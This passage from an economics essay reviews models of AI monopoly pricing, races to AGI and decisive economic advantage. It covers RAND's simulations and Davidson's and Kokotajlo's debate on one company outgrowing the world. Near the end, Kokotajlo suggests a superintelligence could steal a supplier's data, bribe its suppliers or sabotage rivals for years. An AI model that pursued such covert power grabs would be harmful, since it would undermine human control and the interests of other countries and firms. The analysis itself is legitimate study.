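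Lehr and Restrepo argue against taxing AI because a monopolist's high price already protects workers. In their $100 job, the seller charges $66, which is $16 above cost, and that markup discourages automation just as a $16 tax would. An additional tax would raise the price for customers who already get too little AI, and would help workers only modestly. This weakens the case for the tax on automated tasks in *The AI Layoff Trap*, which doesn't allow for an AI seller with market power. The argument doesn't apply to a tax on the seller's profit, which doesn't change the price. (Restrepo is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

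With superhuman general intelligence, double harm seems the greater danger, because firms would probably have stopped employing people for most tasks and a moderate price rise would not lead firms to rehire them. If AI could build itself, Jackson and Kanik's builders would also lose their jobs. The builders' income in the table would then go to the owners of other scarce inputs, such as chips, energy and land, and a government would have to tax those owners instead.

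### Where the profit goes

The models also differ in who owns the seller. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, foreigners own it, and all its fees leave the country. They suggest that this is also a fair approximation for a domestic seller whose profits don't circulate widely at home. Their model leaves out what happens to the money after that, though the owners would eventually have to spend it on the country's goods or assets, or exchange it with someone who would.

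In Jackson and Kanik's model, the profit is part of domestic output, so the government can tax it and give it to workers. If the owners in the claims example lived in the country and spent their money there, the $181 million would also count as national income, but clerks would still be poorer unless they received some of it.

In both models, owners spend or invest all their income, and everyone who wants a job finds one at some wage. A monopoly in these models can therefore make people poorer, but it can't cause the demand collapse that Imas describes.

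Most countries would buy their AI from American or Chinese companies, so Athey and Scott Morton's assumption fits them better. Jackson and Kanik's fits the United States, whose government could tax the seller's profit directly. Other governments would find that much harder and might have to regulate both fees or help their firms find another supplier.

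## When would a head start become permanent?

A sole seller can charge such prices only until a rival catches up. Some models of the race to AGI assume that no rival ever will. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, imagines two countries that can each deploy AGI at any time. The first to do so is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are

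leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D,

where V is the value of AGI, S is the follower's share of it, π is the chance that the AGI is safe, D is what a catastrophe would cost each country, and I is the cost of deployment. The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a country compares leading with following. Each would rather lead as soon as V exceeds I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π), however terrible the catastrophe.

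Suppose deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs each country 100, and the chance of safety is one half. If the follower gets nothing, both countries race once AGI is worth more than 20, but the leader can expect a net gain only above 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region". If the follower gets 40 percent of AGI's value, the countries race only when AGI is worth more than 100. At 50 percent, neither country wants to go first, however much AGI is worth.

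Tan sets S close to zero because he expects the first country with AGI to dominate every field from research to war. His paper shows what would follow if the prize were winner-take-all, but it isn't evidence that the prize would be winner-take-all.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race in which the first country gets a prize A and the second gets a prize B. If one country cuts corners on safety and the other doesn't, the careful country's chance of being first falls from one half to x, and both bear a cost c. Both countries will race if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Suppose A is 100, x is 0.3 and c is 10. If B is zero, the left side is 20, so they race. If B is 60, the left side is 8, and an agreement to be careful can hold. Abraham and colleagues add that coming second could be an advantage, since followers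 may benefit from the leader's work. But B is an input to their model too, and to calculate it, a model has to follow the two countries after the first one succeeds.

### Four gaps between two blocs

Tobias Sytsma does this in RAND's report on decisive economic advantage. His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, which produce the same good using capital, people and AI that can do any human job. It tracks four gaps between them:

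- technology (x), or how good each bloc's AI is
- deployment (z), or how much productive work the AI does
- hardware (h), or how much AI each bloc's chips, data centres and power supply can run
- capital (k), which covers everything else, such as factories and railways.

Each gap is a natural logarithm. Zero means that the blocs are equal, 0.7 means that the leader has twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means that it has a hundred times as much. While hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year by

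technology: λx·x + β·z

deployment: ρ·x + λz·z

hardware: λh·h + μ·y,

where y is the income gap, 0.3k + 0.7(x + z). If the deployment gap grows larger than the hardware gap, the leader no longer has enough machines to run all the AI it wants. Then h takes the place of z in the technology equation and in income, and a further term pulls deployment back towards what the hardware allows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
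|---|---|---|
| λx | how fast a technology gap fades (negative) or feeds itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | how fast a deployment gap fades | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | how fast a hardware gap fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | how much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | how much better technology widens its use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | how much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

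A λx of −0.14, for example, means that a technology gap would halve in five years if nothing else affected it.

The leader begins with a head start of 3 to 24 months, during which it gains a bonus in technology, deployment and hardware. After the bonus fades, even a large lead eventually disappears if the equations make gaps shrink, so the leader has had only a first-mover advantage. If the equations make gaps grow, even a tiny lead keeps widening, and the leader has a decisive economic advantage.

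### The condition for a widening lead

Suppose hardware is plentiful and both λx and λz are negative, so that each gap would fade if left alone. The lead can still widen if technology and deployment reinforce each other strongly enough. The condition is

β × ρ > λx × λz.

RAND illustrates this with a case called the "development flywheel", where β and ρ are both 0.9 and λx and λz are both −0.2. The left side is then 0.81 and the right side is 0.04. Suppose the technology gap is 0.1, a lead of about 10 percent. Better technology widens the deployment gap until it reaches 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.45. The experience gained from that extra use adds 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.4, to the technology gap each year, while imitation removes only 0.02, so the lead grows very fast.

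In another case, the "scaling wall", β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1, and λx and λz are both −0.25, so the left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625. The same technology gap of 0.1 leads to a deployment gap of only 0.04. Experience adds 0.002 a year to the technology gap and imitation removes 0.025, so the follower catches up.

When hardware is scarce, the leader has to spend income on hardware before it can deploy more AI, and the condition becomes β × μ > λx × (λh + μ). In RAND's third case, the "stable gap", the lead would widen if hardware were plentiful, because β × ρ is 0.08 and λx × λz is only 0.0225. With scarce hardware, the left side is 0.010 and the right side is 0.015, so the lead shrinks, but so slowly that by these equations half of it would remain after about 30 years. The model classes such a lead as temporary, but the company or country that held it would hardly notice the difference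 from a permanent one.

Scarce hardware doesn't always stop the lead from widening. In the flywheel case, the two sides are 0.09 and 0.02, and the logarithmic gap still doubles about every four and a half years instead of every year. Slow investment in other capital similarly delays a widening income gap but can't close it.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so RAND ran the model 4,000 times with values picked at random from the ranges in the table. It counted the runs in which the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. To reach that ratio, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for all 20 years, which would give it 99 percent of the two blocs' combined income.

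| Head start | Lead fades, fast capital | Lead fades, slow capital | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start makes a hundredfold gap more common but hardly changes how often the lead fades, because fading depends on the feedbacks. In the remaining runs, more than a quarter of the total, the lead grows, but after 20 years the leader's income averages only about 1.3 times the follower's. That ratio would give the leader 57 percent of their combined income, far from winner-take-most.

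Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) had a positive λx, which means that better AI directly helped the leader pull further ahead in AI. RAND calls this an intelligence explosion. In 80 of the other 82 runs, the main cause was income reinvested in hardware, and in the remaining two it was the flywheel of technology and deployment. A leader whose advantage starts with the flywheel usually runs short of hardware. According to RAND's summary, runs with an intelligence explosion took a median of about 10 years to reach a hundredfold gap, though some took only three. Runs without one took a median of about 14.5 years.

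### Could the follower stop it later?

RAND next tested two policies the follower could adopt after the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. One, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains to slow its research and deployment. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

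| Policy from a fivefold gap onwards | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When even strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without it. Acting earlier helped, and with self-reinforcing technology, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower began it early.

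These figures depend on how strong RAND assumed the policies to be. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so a λx of 0.3 would fall to 0.24 and the lead would still reinforce itself. A follower that stole the leader's methods or hired its researchers might lower λx by much more. The right-hand column also comes from only about 80 runs. The contrast between the columns is still believable, because denial acts mostly on hardware and deployment, which matter less when technology alone can drive the lead.

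### How much of the result is an assumption?

The shares of runs depend on the ranges RAND chose, so they are not probabilities. RAND picked λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in about 62 percent of the runs. With these ranges, a positive λx always produces a widening lead. Roughly 2,500 runs started with self-reinforcing technology, and 78 percent of them reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 did, or about 5 percent.

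So someone who expects technology gaps to fade, as they have in the past, should use this model's 5 percent figure instead of 39 to 62 percent. RAND's summary states that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions". This is true of a lead that merely widens, which happened in more than 40 percent of the runs with a negative λx. But it is misleading about a hundredfold gap, which nearly always required a kind of λx that the full report describes as having no historical precedent.

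The upper limit of 0.50 comes from multiplying four numbers. AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. RAND assumes that automated research would make this growth four times as fast, which adds three times the current rate. It also assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after rivals imitate it. The product is 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.53.

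This figure has two problems. First, it describes how fast the leader would pull ahead, but the model multiplies λx by the lead, so the leader's extra speed grows with its lead. Second, the calculation assumes that only the leader automates its research. If the follower did so six months later, the leader would by then have gained 0.53 × ½ ≈ 0.26, a technology lead of about 30 percent, but it would no longer be the only one with automated research.

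The values of β may also be too high. Even with a negative λx, values in the middle of the ranges easily pass the test for a widening lead when hardware is plentiful (0.25 against 0.034), and the result is close only when hardware is scarce (0.026 against 0.028). A β of 0.5 is a very strong effect. If OpenAI's nearly fivefold lead over Anthropic in paying consumers were the deployment gap, a β of 0.5 would have more than doubled OpenAI's technological lead in a year, but Anthropic caught up. Consumer subscriptions are a poor measure of AI use across an economy, but they provide no evidence of an effect this large.

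### Constant parameters, perfect substitution and missing trade

RAND also holds each parameter constant for 20 years, which matters much when growth compounds. With a λx of 0.25 and no other feedback, a technology lead of 10 percent grows to 22 percent after three years. After 20 years, the leader's technology is more than a million times as good as the follower's. An intelligence explosion that ran into physical limits after three years would therefore leave a fairly ordinary lead.

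Catching up may also get easier as the gap widens, because the follower has more to copy. Suppose the leader's AI widens the gap by 30% a year, while imitation narrows it by 10% plus another 10 percentage points for every unit of the gap. The gap then stops growing at 2 units, when the leader's technology is about seven times as good as the follower's. RAND acknowledges that this kind of catch-up would keep the gap finite, but expects the gap to be very large. Catching up could also get harder as the gap widens, if a follower that has fallen far behind no longer understands what it is trying to copy.

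The assumption that AI can replace any worker is less of a problem here, because superhuman general intelligence could do so by definition, but it fits the years before such AI exists less well. RAND's appendix allows people and AI to be imperfect substitutes. While people still do much of the work, 10 percent more AI labour might add only 5 percent to a bloc's effective labour, so a lead in deployment has less effect on income. As AI takes over more of the work, the gain in effective labour approaches the full 10 percent. Imperfect substitution would slow the widening of a lead, mostly in the early years, but would not rule it out.

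Leaving out trade could matter more. The model's blocs don't sell each other goods or AI services. In reality, a follower could rent the leader's AI and use it at home, which would narrow the deployment gap without any inventions of its own. But a sole seller could set fees high enough to take much of the benefit, and the follower might stop developing its own AI. RAND accepts that trade could either widen or narrow the gaps. The model also omits other countries, although a third country that made the chips could sell them to both sides.

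Finally, the model measures the incomes of whole blocs. Because it assumes competitive markets, it includes no monopoly profit and can't show whether any company would get rich. A bloc could reach a hundredfold lead while its AI companies competed so hard that the first builder earned little.

### Does AI speed up AI research enough?

Nearly all the extreme results need a positive λx, so the most useful evidence concerns AI that helps to build better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that such help could compress years of progress into months or less through better software alone, and that preliminary evidence suggests this is possible. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation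 of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated how strong the feedback would have to be for an acceleration to sustain itself, meaning that it would continue with no growth in staff or chips. In their figures, research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have grown at about the same rate, so doubling research effort roughly doubles efficiency. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research productivity, an increase of roughly 15 percent per point.

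The actual productivity gain has been at most about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of 9 percent per point. A self-sustaining loop would have needed about a ninefold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

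But they also find that the feedback is getting stronger. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, models released in 2025 did better half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. However, new algorithms may need ever larger experiments to test them, and the easiest improvements may soon run out. The estimate also leaves out models newer than Opus 4.8, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

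Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts the feedback closer to the threshold for accelerating progress. He argues that AI must improve quickly in two ways. It must become able to do a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will slow overall progress. It must also do more research per chip, or a fixed number of chips will be spread over more and more tasks. He estimates a return for each kind of improvement, and each return must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating with the same people and chips.

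| | Best estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research tasks AI can do | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Research per unit of computing | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Like RAND's shares, this figure depends on the ranges he chose, and he warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The speed of efficiency gains accounts for nearly half of the uncertainty, and published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of about ten. The model also leaves out the need for chips to run experiments and to train models, and either need could stop an explosion that the model allows.

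### From faster progress to a wider lead

An intelligence explosion would not automatically make λx positive, because the follower's research would speed up too. Suppose the logarithm of technology rises by 1 a year, and each 1 percent improvement in technology raises that rate by 0.07 percent. Progress then accelerates by itself. A leader that is 10 percent ahead improves about 0.7 percent faster than the follower, which adds roughly 0.007 a year to a gap of 0.1. If imitation closes 15 percent of the gap a year, it removes 0.015, so the lead shrinks even during the intelligence explosion.

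This can change as the explosion speeds up. If progress became three times as fast and imitation did not, the leader would add 0.021 a year to the same gap, and the lead would begin to widen. So λx could start negative and later turn positive, which a model with constant parameters can't represent.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a belief, common among those who expect one country to dominate, that any gap could only grow once AI does the research. That would follow if each side's progress depended only on its own AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that does its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader. Suppose the leader gains 3 points a month, the follower would gain 1 on its own, and learning closes a tenth of the gap each month. The gap stops growing at 20 points. If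 the leader speeds up to 30 points a month while the follower's own research stays at 1, the gap grows toward 290 points. How far ahead the leader gets therefore depends largely on whether the follower's research speeds up soon after the leader's does.

*Agreements Have a Clock* also distinguishes the capability gap from the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The gap can grow even if the lag stays constant. If AI doubles in efficiency every six months, a follower six months behind is half as efficient as the leader. If it doubles every month, the same follower is 64 times less efficient. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that companies with small differences in technical skill could end up with large differences in power. The follower would still reach the leader's present level in six months, so the lead would be permanent only if the leader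 used those months to do something irreversible, or if its customers no longer wanted a model that was six months out of date.

So far, AI's help with research hasn't let any company widen its lead. Anthropic's engineers completed about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but in November the two best models on sale were roughly equal. This suggests that λx is below zero between the leading companies, although feedback that is still getting stronger could change this quickly.

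### Leads that faded

Past leads in technology have faded too. RAND's summary cites Britain's monopoly on machinery, which Britain tried to protect, and America's dominance in semiconductors. Rivals copied the technology in both cases, and further improvements became harder to find.

The full RAND report uses history to judge how fast leads fade. Economists usually assume that knowledge from research loses about 15 percent of its value each year, a rate that would halve a lead in under five years. Smartphones took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent of users. A lead that faded this slowly could still make its holder very rich, since the AI company in the earlier example needed only a year's lead to break even.

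The most cited case in AI is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese laboratory released in January 2025 while American export controls limited its access to chips. It appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to RAND's summary, DeepSeek closed a gap in technology but not in deployment or hardware, though many people took the release as proof that leads in AI cannot last. Anyone can copy a published model in hours, but a chip factory takes two and a half to six and a half years to build, and a data centre can take more than five. If superhuman general intelligence spread in the same way, whoever had the most chips and power to run it would have the longest lead, and that might not be the company or country that built it first.

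## Would the leader sell its intelligence or keep it?

While its lead lasts, a company with the best AI can use its chips in two ways. It can rent the AI to customers, which brings in money immediately but shares the gains with them and, eventually, with rivals who learn from the product. Or it can keep the best system to itself and compete in its would-be customers' markets, for example by designing drugs itself instead of renting the system to drug companies.

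Suppose the leader has one data centre free for a year. A drug company that rented it would make an extra $100 million before rent, but with rivals close behind, the leader could charge only $30 million. The drug company might also use the model's answers to train a cheaper one, which would cost the leader $5 million in later sales. If the leader designed drugs itself, it might make only $15 million, because it would lack laboratories and experience with regulators.

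| Situation | Selling earns | Keeping earns |
|---|---|---|
| As described | $25 million | $15 million |
| No rival is close, so the fee rises to $80 million | $75 million | $15 million |
| The leader has its own laboratories | $25 million | $60 million |
| Customers copy quickly, which costs $20 million in later sales | $10 million | $15 million |

A longer lead can favor selling the intelligence, because the leader can charge more, or keeping it, because the leader has more time to acquire laboratories. A sole seller whose fees captured the whole $100 million would have no reason to enter the drug business. If the leader had idle chips, it could both sell to drug companies and compete with them, though they might not want to send their research plans to a competitor.

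### What pushes a leader each way

At present the leader would have a strong reason to sell, because it would need the cash. Anthropic, for example, is relying on customers to pay for most of the computing it has committed to buy. A company that stopped selling would have to persuade investors to pay for years of computing in the hope of larger profits from drugs or software.

Scarce chips make the choice harder, because the leader can't use the computing time it sells for its own work. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks. After that, subscribers would have to pay by use until the company had enough capacity. Customers who already paid by the token had full access from the first day. The shortage led Anthropic to limit access for flat-rate customers, but the company kept selling the model.

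A company might earn more by using its chips for its own research if AI could do that research by itself. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (9 June 2026), the model behind Fable 5 didn't seem close to replacing the company's research staff, and Anthropic saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. A model that did double the pace would give its builder a much stronger reason to keep it rather than sell it.

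Customers often own something the leader needs. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had made a change across 50 million lines of the company's code in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic couldn't have earned anything from that work without Stripe, because the code was Stripe's. The leader could more easily enter markets that need little equipment or private information, such as films and video games.

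Drug design lies somewhere in between. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that its own protein experts had sped up parts of the process about tenfold, and that it was investigating strong candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. A candidate still needs years of trials, and someone has to manufacture the drug. Anthropic would need a partner for this work or would have to become a drug company.

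The law can also favour either selling the AI or keeping it. Competition authorities might act against a company that used the best AI to take over its customers' industries, which gives the leader a reason to sell. But a government that considers the AI dangerous can forbid its sale.

### Models held back in 2026

Anthropic's documents describe the clearest case of a company holding back a strong model. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic wanted better safeguards before a general release. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that a public version followed in less than three months.

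That public version was Fable 5. Anthropic released the same model to selected partners as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request. If a request concerns cybersecurity or most topics in biology and chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. More than 95 percent of sessions used only Fable 5. Both versions cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

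Two other classifiers are relevant to competition. One looks for distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic feared that distillation would spread its model's abilities to developers in authoritarian countries, who might release them without safeguards. The other looks for work on building frontier AI, such as the design of AI chips. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude. Anthropic gives safety reasons for these restrictions, but they also protect its lead, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive counted. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the limits on Fable 5's users as unprecedented.

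Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, and the company shut off every customer to be sure of complying (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees too (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Officials feared that users could get around the safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported. On 26 June they let a small group of defenders use Mythos 5 again, and four days later they lifted the controls on both models. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive to Anthropic an escalation in the use of export controls (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos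 5*).

The next release also came in two versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes Fable 5.1 as the model for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 went only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

None of these documents describes a company that withheld a model in order to enter its customers' markets, though such documents are a poor guide to models that a company has never announced. The closest case is in biology, where in June Anthropic's own scientists were designing drugs with Mythos 5 while most outside biologists got answers from Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it restricted access because of the danger of biological weapons, and it promised access to selected researchers within weeks, so this is weak evidence of a commercial motive. But it shows that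 a safety rule can unintentionally give the builder a head start in a customer's field.

### Why accelerating growth matters

Selling makes both sides richer, so a leader that wanted only the highest income would sell a great deal, but one that wanted the largest share of the world economy might not. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could reach a decisive strategic advantage by gaining such a share, without attacking anybody. He calls the post speculative and gives two arguments, one about accelerating growth and one about unclaimed resources.

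The first argument is about accelerating growth. If two countries both grow by a steady 3 percent a year and one is a year ahead, its economy stays 3 percent larger. The economy of machines that make machines also grew at a steady rate, because each machine always produced the same amount. But if the machines also do research that makes each of them more productive, every doubling of output can take less time than the last. Davidson expects something like this after AGI, because a country could then turn output into more workers, who would produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

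A simple formula for growth of this kind is

output = 1 ÷ (T − t),

where t is the date and T is a fixed date in the future. Suppose the follower takes the same path one year later. When the leader has x years left before T, its output is 1 ÷ x and the follower's is 1 ÷ (x + 1). The leader's economy is then 1 + 1/x times as large as the follower's.

| Time left before T | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
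|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.1 years (about five weeks) | 10.00 | 0.91 | 11 |

The follower falls further behind in size even though it is never more than a year behind in time, as with the capability gap between AI developers.

The formula has to break down before T, when it would give infinite output. It has output doubling each time the remaining time halves, so the last second alone would contain an unlimited number of doublings. Real machines take time to copy themselves, and they need energy and materials. The size of the lead depends on which limit comes first. If machines can't double faster than once a month, growth becomes steady again, and a leader one year ahead ends up 12 doublings ahead, with 4,096 times the follower's output. If the economy runs out of resources and stops growing, the follower reaches the same level a year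 later and the lead disappears.

In a footnote to Forethought's post, Davidson gives the example of a leader whose economy is 50 percent larger than the follower's. At 3 percent growth, the leader is 14 years ahead. If growth later speeds up until output doubles every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings. The leader's economy is then 128 times as large as the follower's and produces more than 99 percent of their combined output.

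### Trade, copying and the effort required

Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade with each other grow more as a single large economy would. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

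He thinks the United States could get there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 72 percent of the total. The same calculation gives China two thirds. The precedent is weak, since Britain took four centuries to go from 1 percent to 8 percent. A bloc could more plausibly get there, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

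Cutting off trade would hurt the leader's economy, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines a break that cuts everyone's output to a third. At today's 3 percent growth, recovery would take about 37 years. If output doubled every month, it would take about seven weeks, so a leader might well accept the loss. The example assumes that the break hurts both sides equally, but the side without the chip factories might suffer more. The leader could also separate gradually, or threaten a break to get better terms.

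Davidson considers copying a much more serious obstacle. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technologies that others had already invented. He writes that even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to build. A rival can also train its models on answers it buys from the leader, or take apart a robot to copy its design.

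His example of German factories shows why selling AI would spread technology even if the best AI stayed American. An American AI would be most valuable if it had workers, machines and raw materials to direct, and most of these are outside the United States. So AI companies would compete to run factories in Germany, among other places. These factories would build the first advanced robots, which would build the next ones, also in Germany. A single American AI company might take most of the profit through its fees, but if several competed, the German firms might keep most of it.

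To stop foreign sales from reducing America's share, the American government would have to forbid deals that make both parties richer. An American company that sells to a German factory collects the fee, but other German firms also learn from the technology, and the United States as a whole bears the resulting loss of share. In the layoff trap, too, a company gains from a decision that spreads losses to others. If the government did ban the sales, Chinese companies might take the business.

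People might also refuse to join a coalition to outgrow everyone else, because they could be left behind next. If 51 people out of 100 could combine to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. Davidson doesn't think this fear would stop a single country, whose government could prevent a breakaway, or a bloc with a shared ideology.

He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power and wanted to dominate might also try. The order of June 2026 shows that a government can stop sales of an AI overnight. But the company lost its American customers too, and the government gave up the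 ban within three weeks.

### Energy from space

Davidson's second argument is that the leader could make its advantage last by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have almost all the energy in the solar system. Once the leader reaches the limits of technology, other countries will eventually catch up technologically. But if it has claimed 90 percent of the solar system by then, they still won't have as much energy.

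It is less clear that space could make a country dominant in the first place. A country with 60 percent of world output might claim only 60 percent of the new resources, especially if other countries anticipated the expansion into space. Davidson leaves open whether being first would bring a larger share.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, objected in a comment on Forethought's post that a larger economy doesn't let a country dominate one with nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't impose its will there. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, but replied that a country which controlled space would still decide most of humanity's long-run future, and that a large enough lead in technology might eventually overcome nuclear deterrence. The objection is strong while the leader is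 still on Earth.

### Could one company do it by selling its second-best AI?

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It would then need more machines, buildings and other physical capital than everyone else combined. He puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion, far more than a company could buy, so its machines would have to multiply before a rival caught up. If it started with $1 trillion of capital and had nine months, the capital would need to double every month:

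$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion.

Davidson expected capital to double in about a year just after AGI. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He thought success unlikely but surprisingly plausible.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of the *AI 2027* scenario, thought it much more plausible. He had already argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) that a leader could win without a sudden jump in technology, though he later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments was flawed. In the comments on Davidson's post, he described a company that uses its best AI only in house and sells the second-best, along with drugs, films, software and consulting. Customers buy because other companies' AI is far worse. The company spends the income on raw materials and labour for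 robot factories, and no longer needs the money once the factories can expand on their own.

Davidson replied that the leader would need help from firms such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips. ASML could demand a large part of the gains, or wait six months and deal with the second AI company instead. Kokotajlo answered that a superintelligence could steal ASML's data, buy the firm or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that theft would work, because ASML keeps important data offline and in people's heads, and he expected that starting again with its suppliers would take many months. But he conceded that if the leader could sabotage its rivals for years, ASML would have nobody else to wait for. He said this was probably Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

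They also disagreed about copying. Kokotajlo argued that if AI made progress a hundred times faster, human engineers would still take months to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson objected that the engineers would have AI too, and that copying a finished product should speed up at least as much as inventing it. They had different situations in mind. Kokotajlo meant a leader whose rivals had nothing comparable, whereas Davidson meant one with a Chinese competitor six months behind and American AI on sale in Europe. Davidson then agreed that, in a fast enough intelligence explosion, a six-month lead could leave Germany unable to keep up even with Chinese AI. He added that Germany might still catch up if AI stopped improving with years of factory and robot building still to go.

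Whether Germany could use the leader's own AI for copying would depend on how the leader sold it. Davidson pointed out that a company that had invented the new products itself would have good reason to stop customers from using its AI to copy them. Anthropic already bans customers from using Claude to build competing models, though this rule covers only AI. A company that sold AI to many inventors would have less reason to care whether a buyer was American or German, so the government would have to intervene to keep the profits at home.

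Kokotajlo's plan depends on the leader's second-best model being better than anyone else's best. In late 2026, no company is close to having that lead. If Anthropic or OpenAI sold only its second-best model, many customers would go to the other. The plan could become realistic after a rapid intelligence explosion, but a leader would have to get well ahead before it could hold anything back without losing many customers.

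Davidson moved some way towards Kokotajlo's view during the exchange. He now thought the race should start when the AI's rapid self-improvement ends, by which time it could design much better robots. But he also lowered the starting capital to about $250 billion and the lead to about six months. If its capital doubled every month, the company would end up with $16 trillion, or 4 percent of the world's $400 trillion in capital. To pass that total, it would have to double its capital every 17 days on average. Davidson noted that doubling times might shorten and that the rest of the world wouldn't put all its capital into growth, but he would still bet against the company.

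## Who would own the returns?

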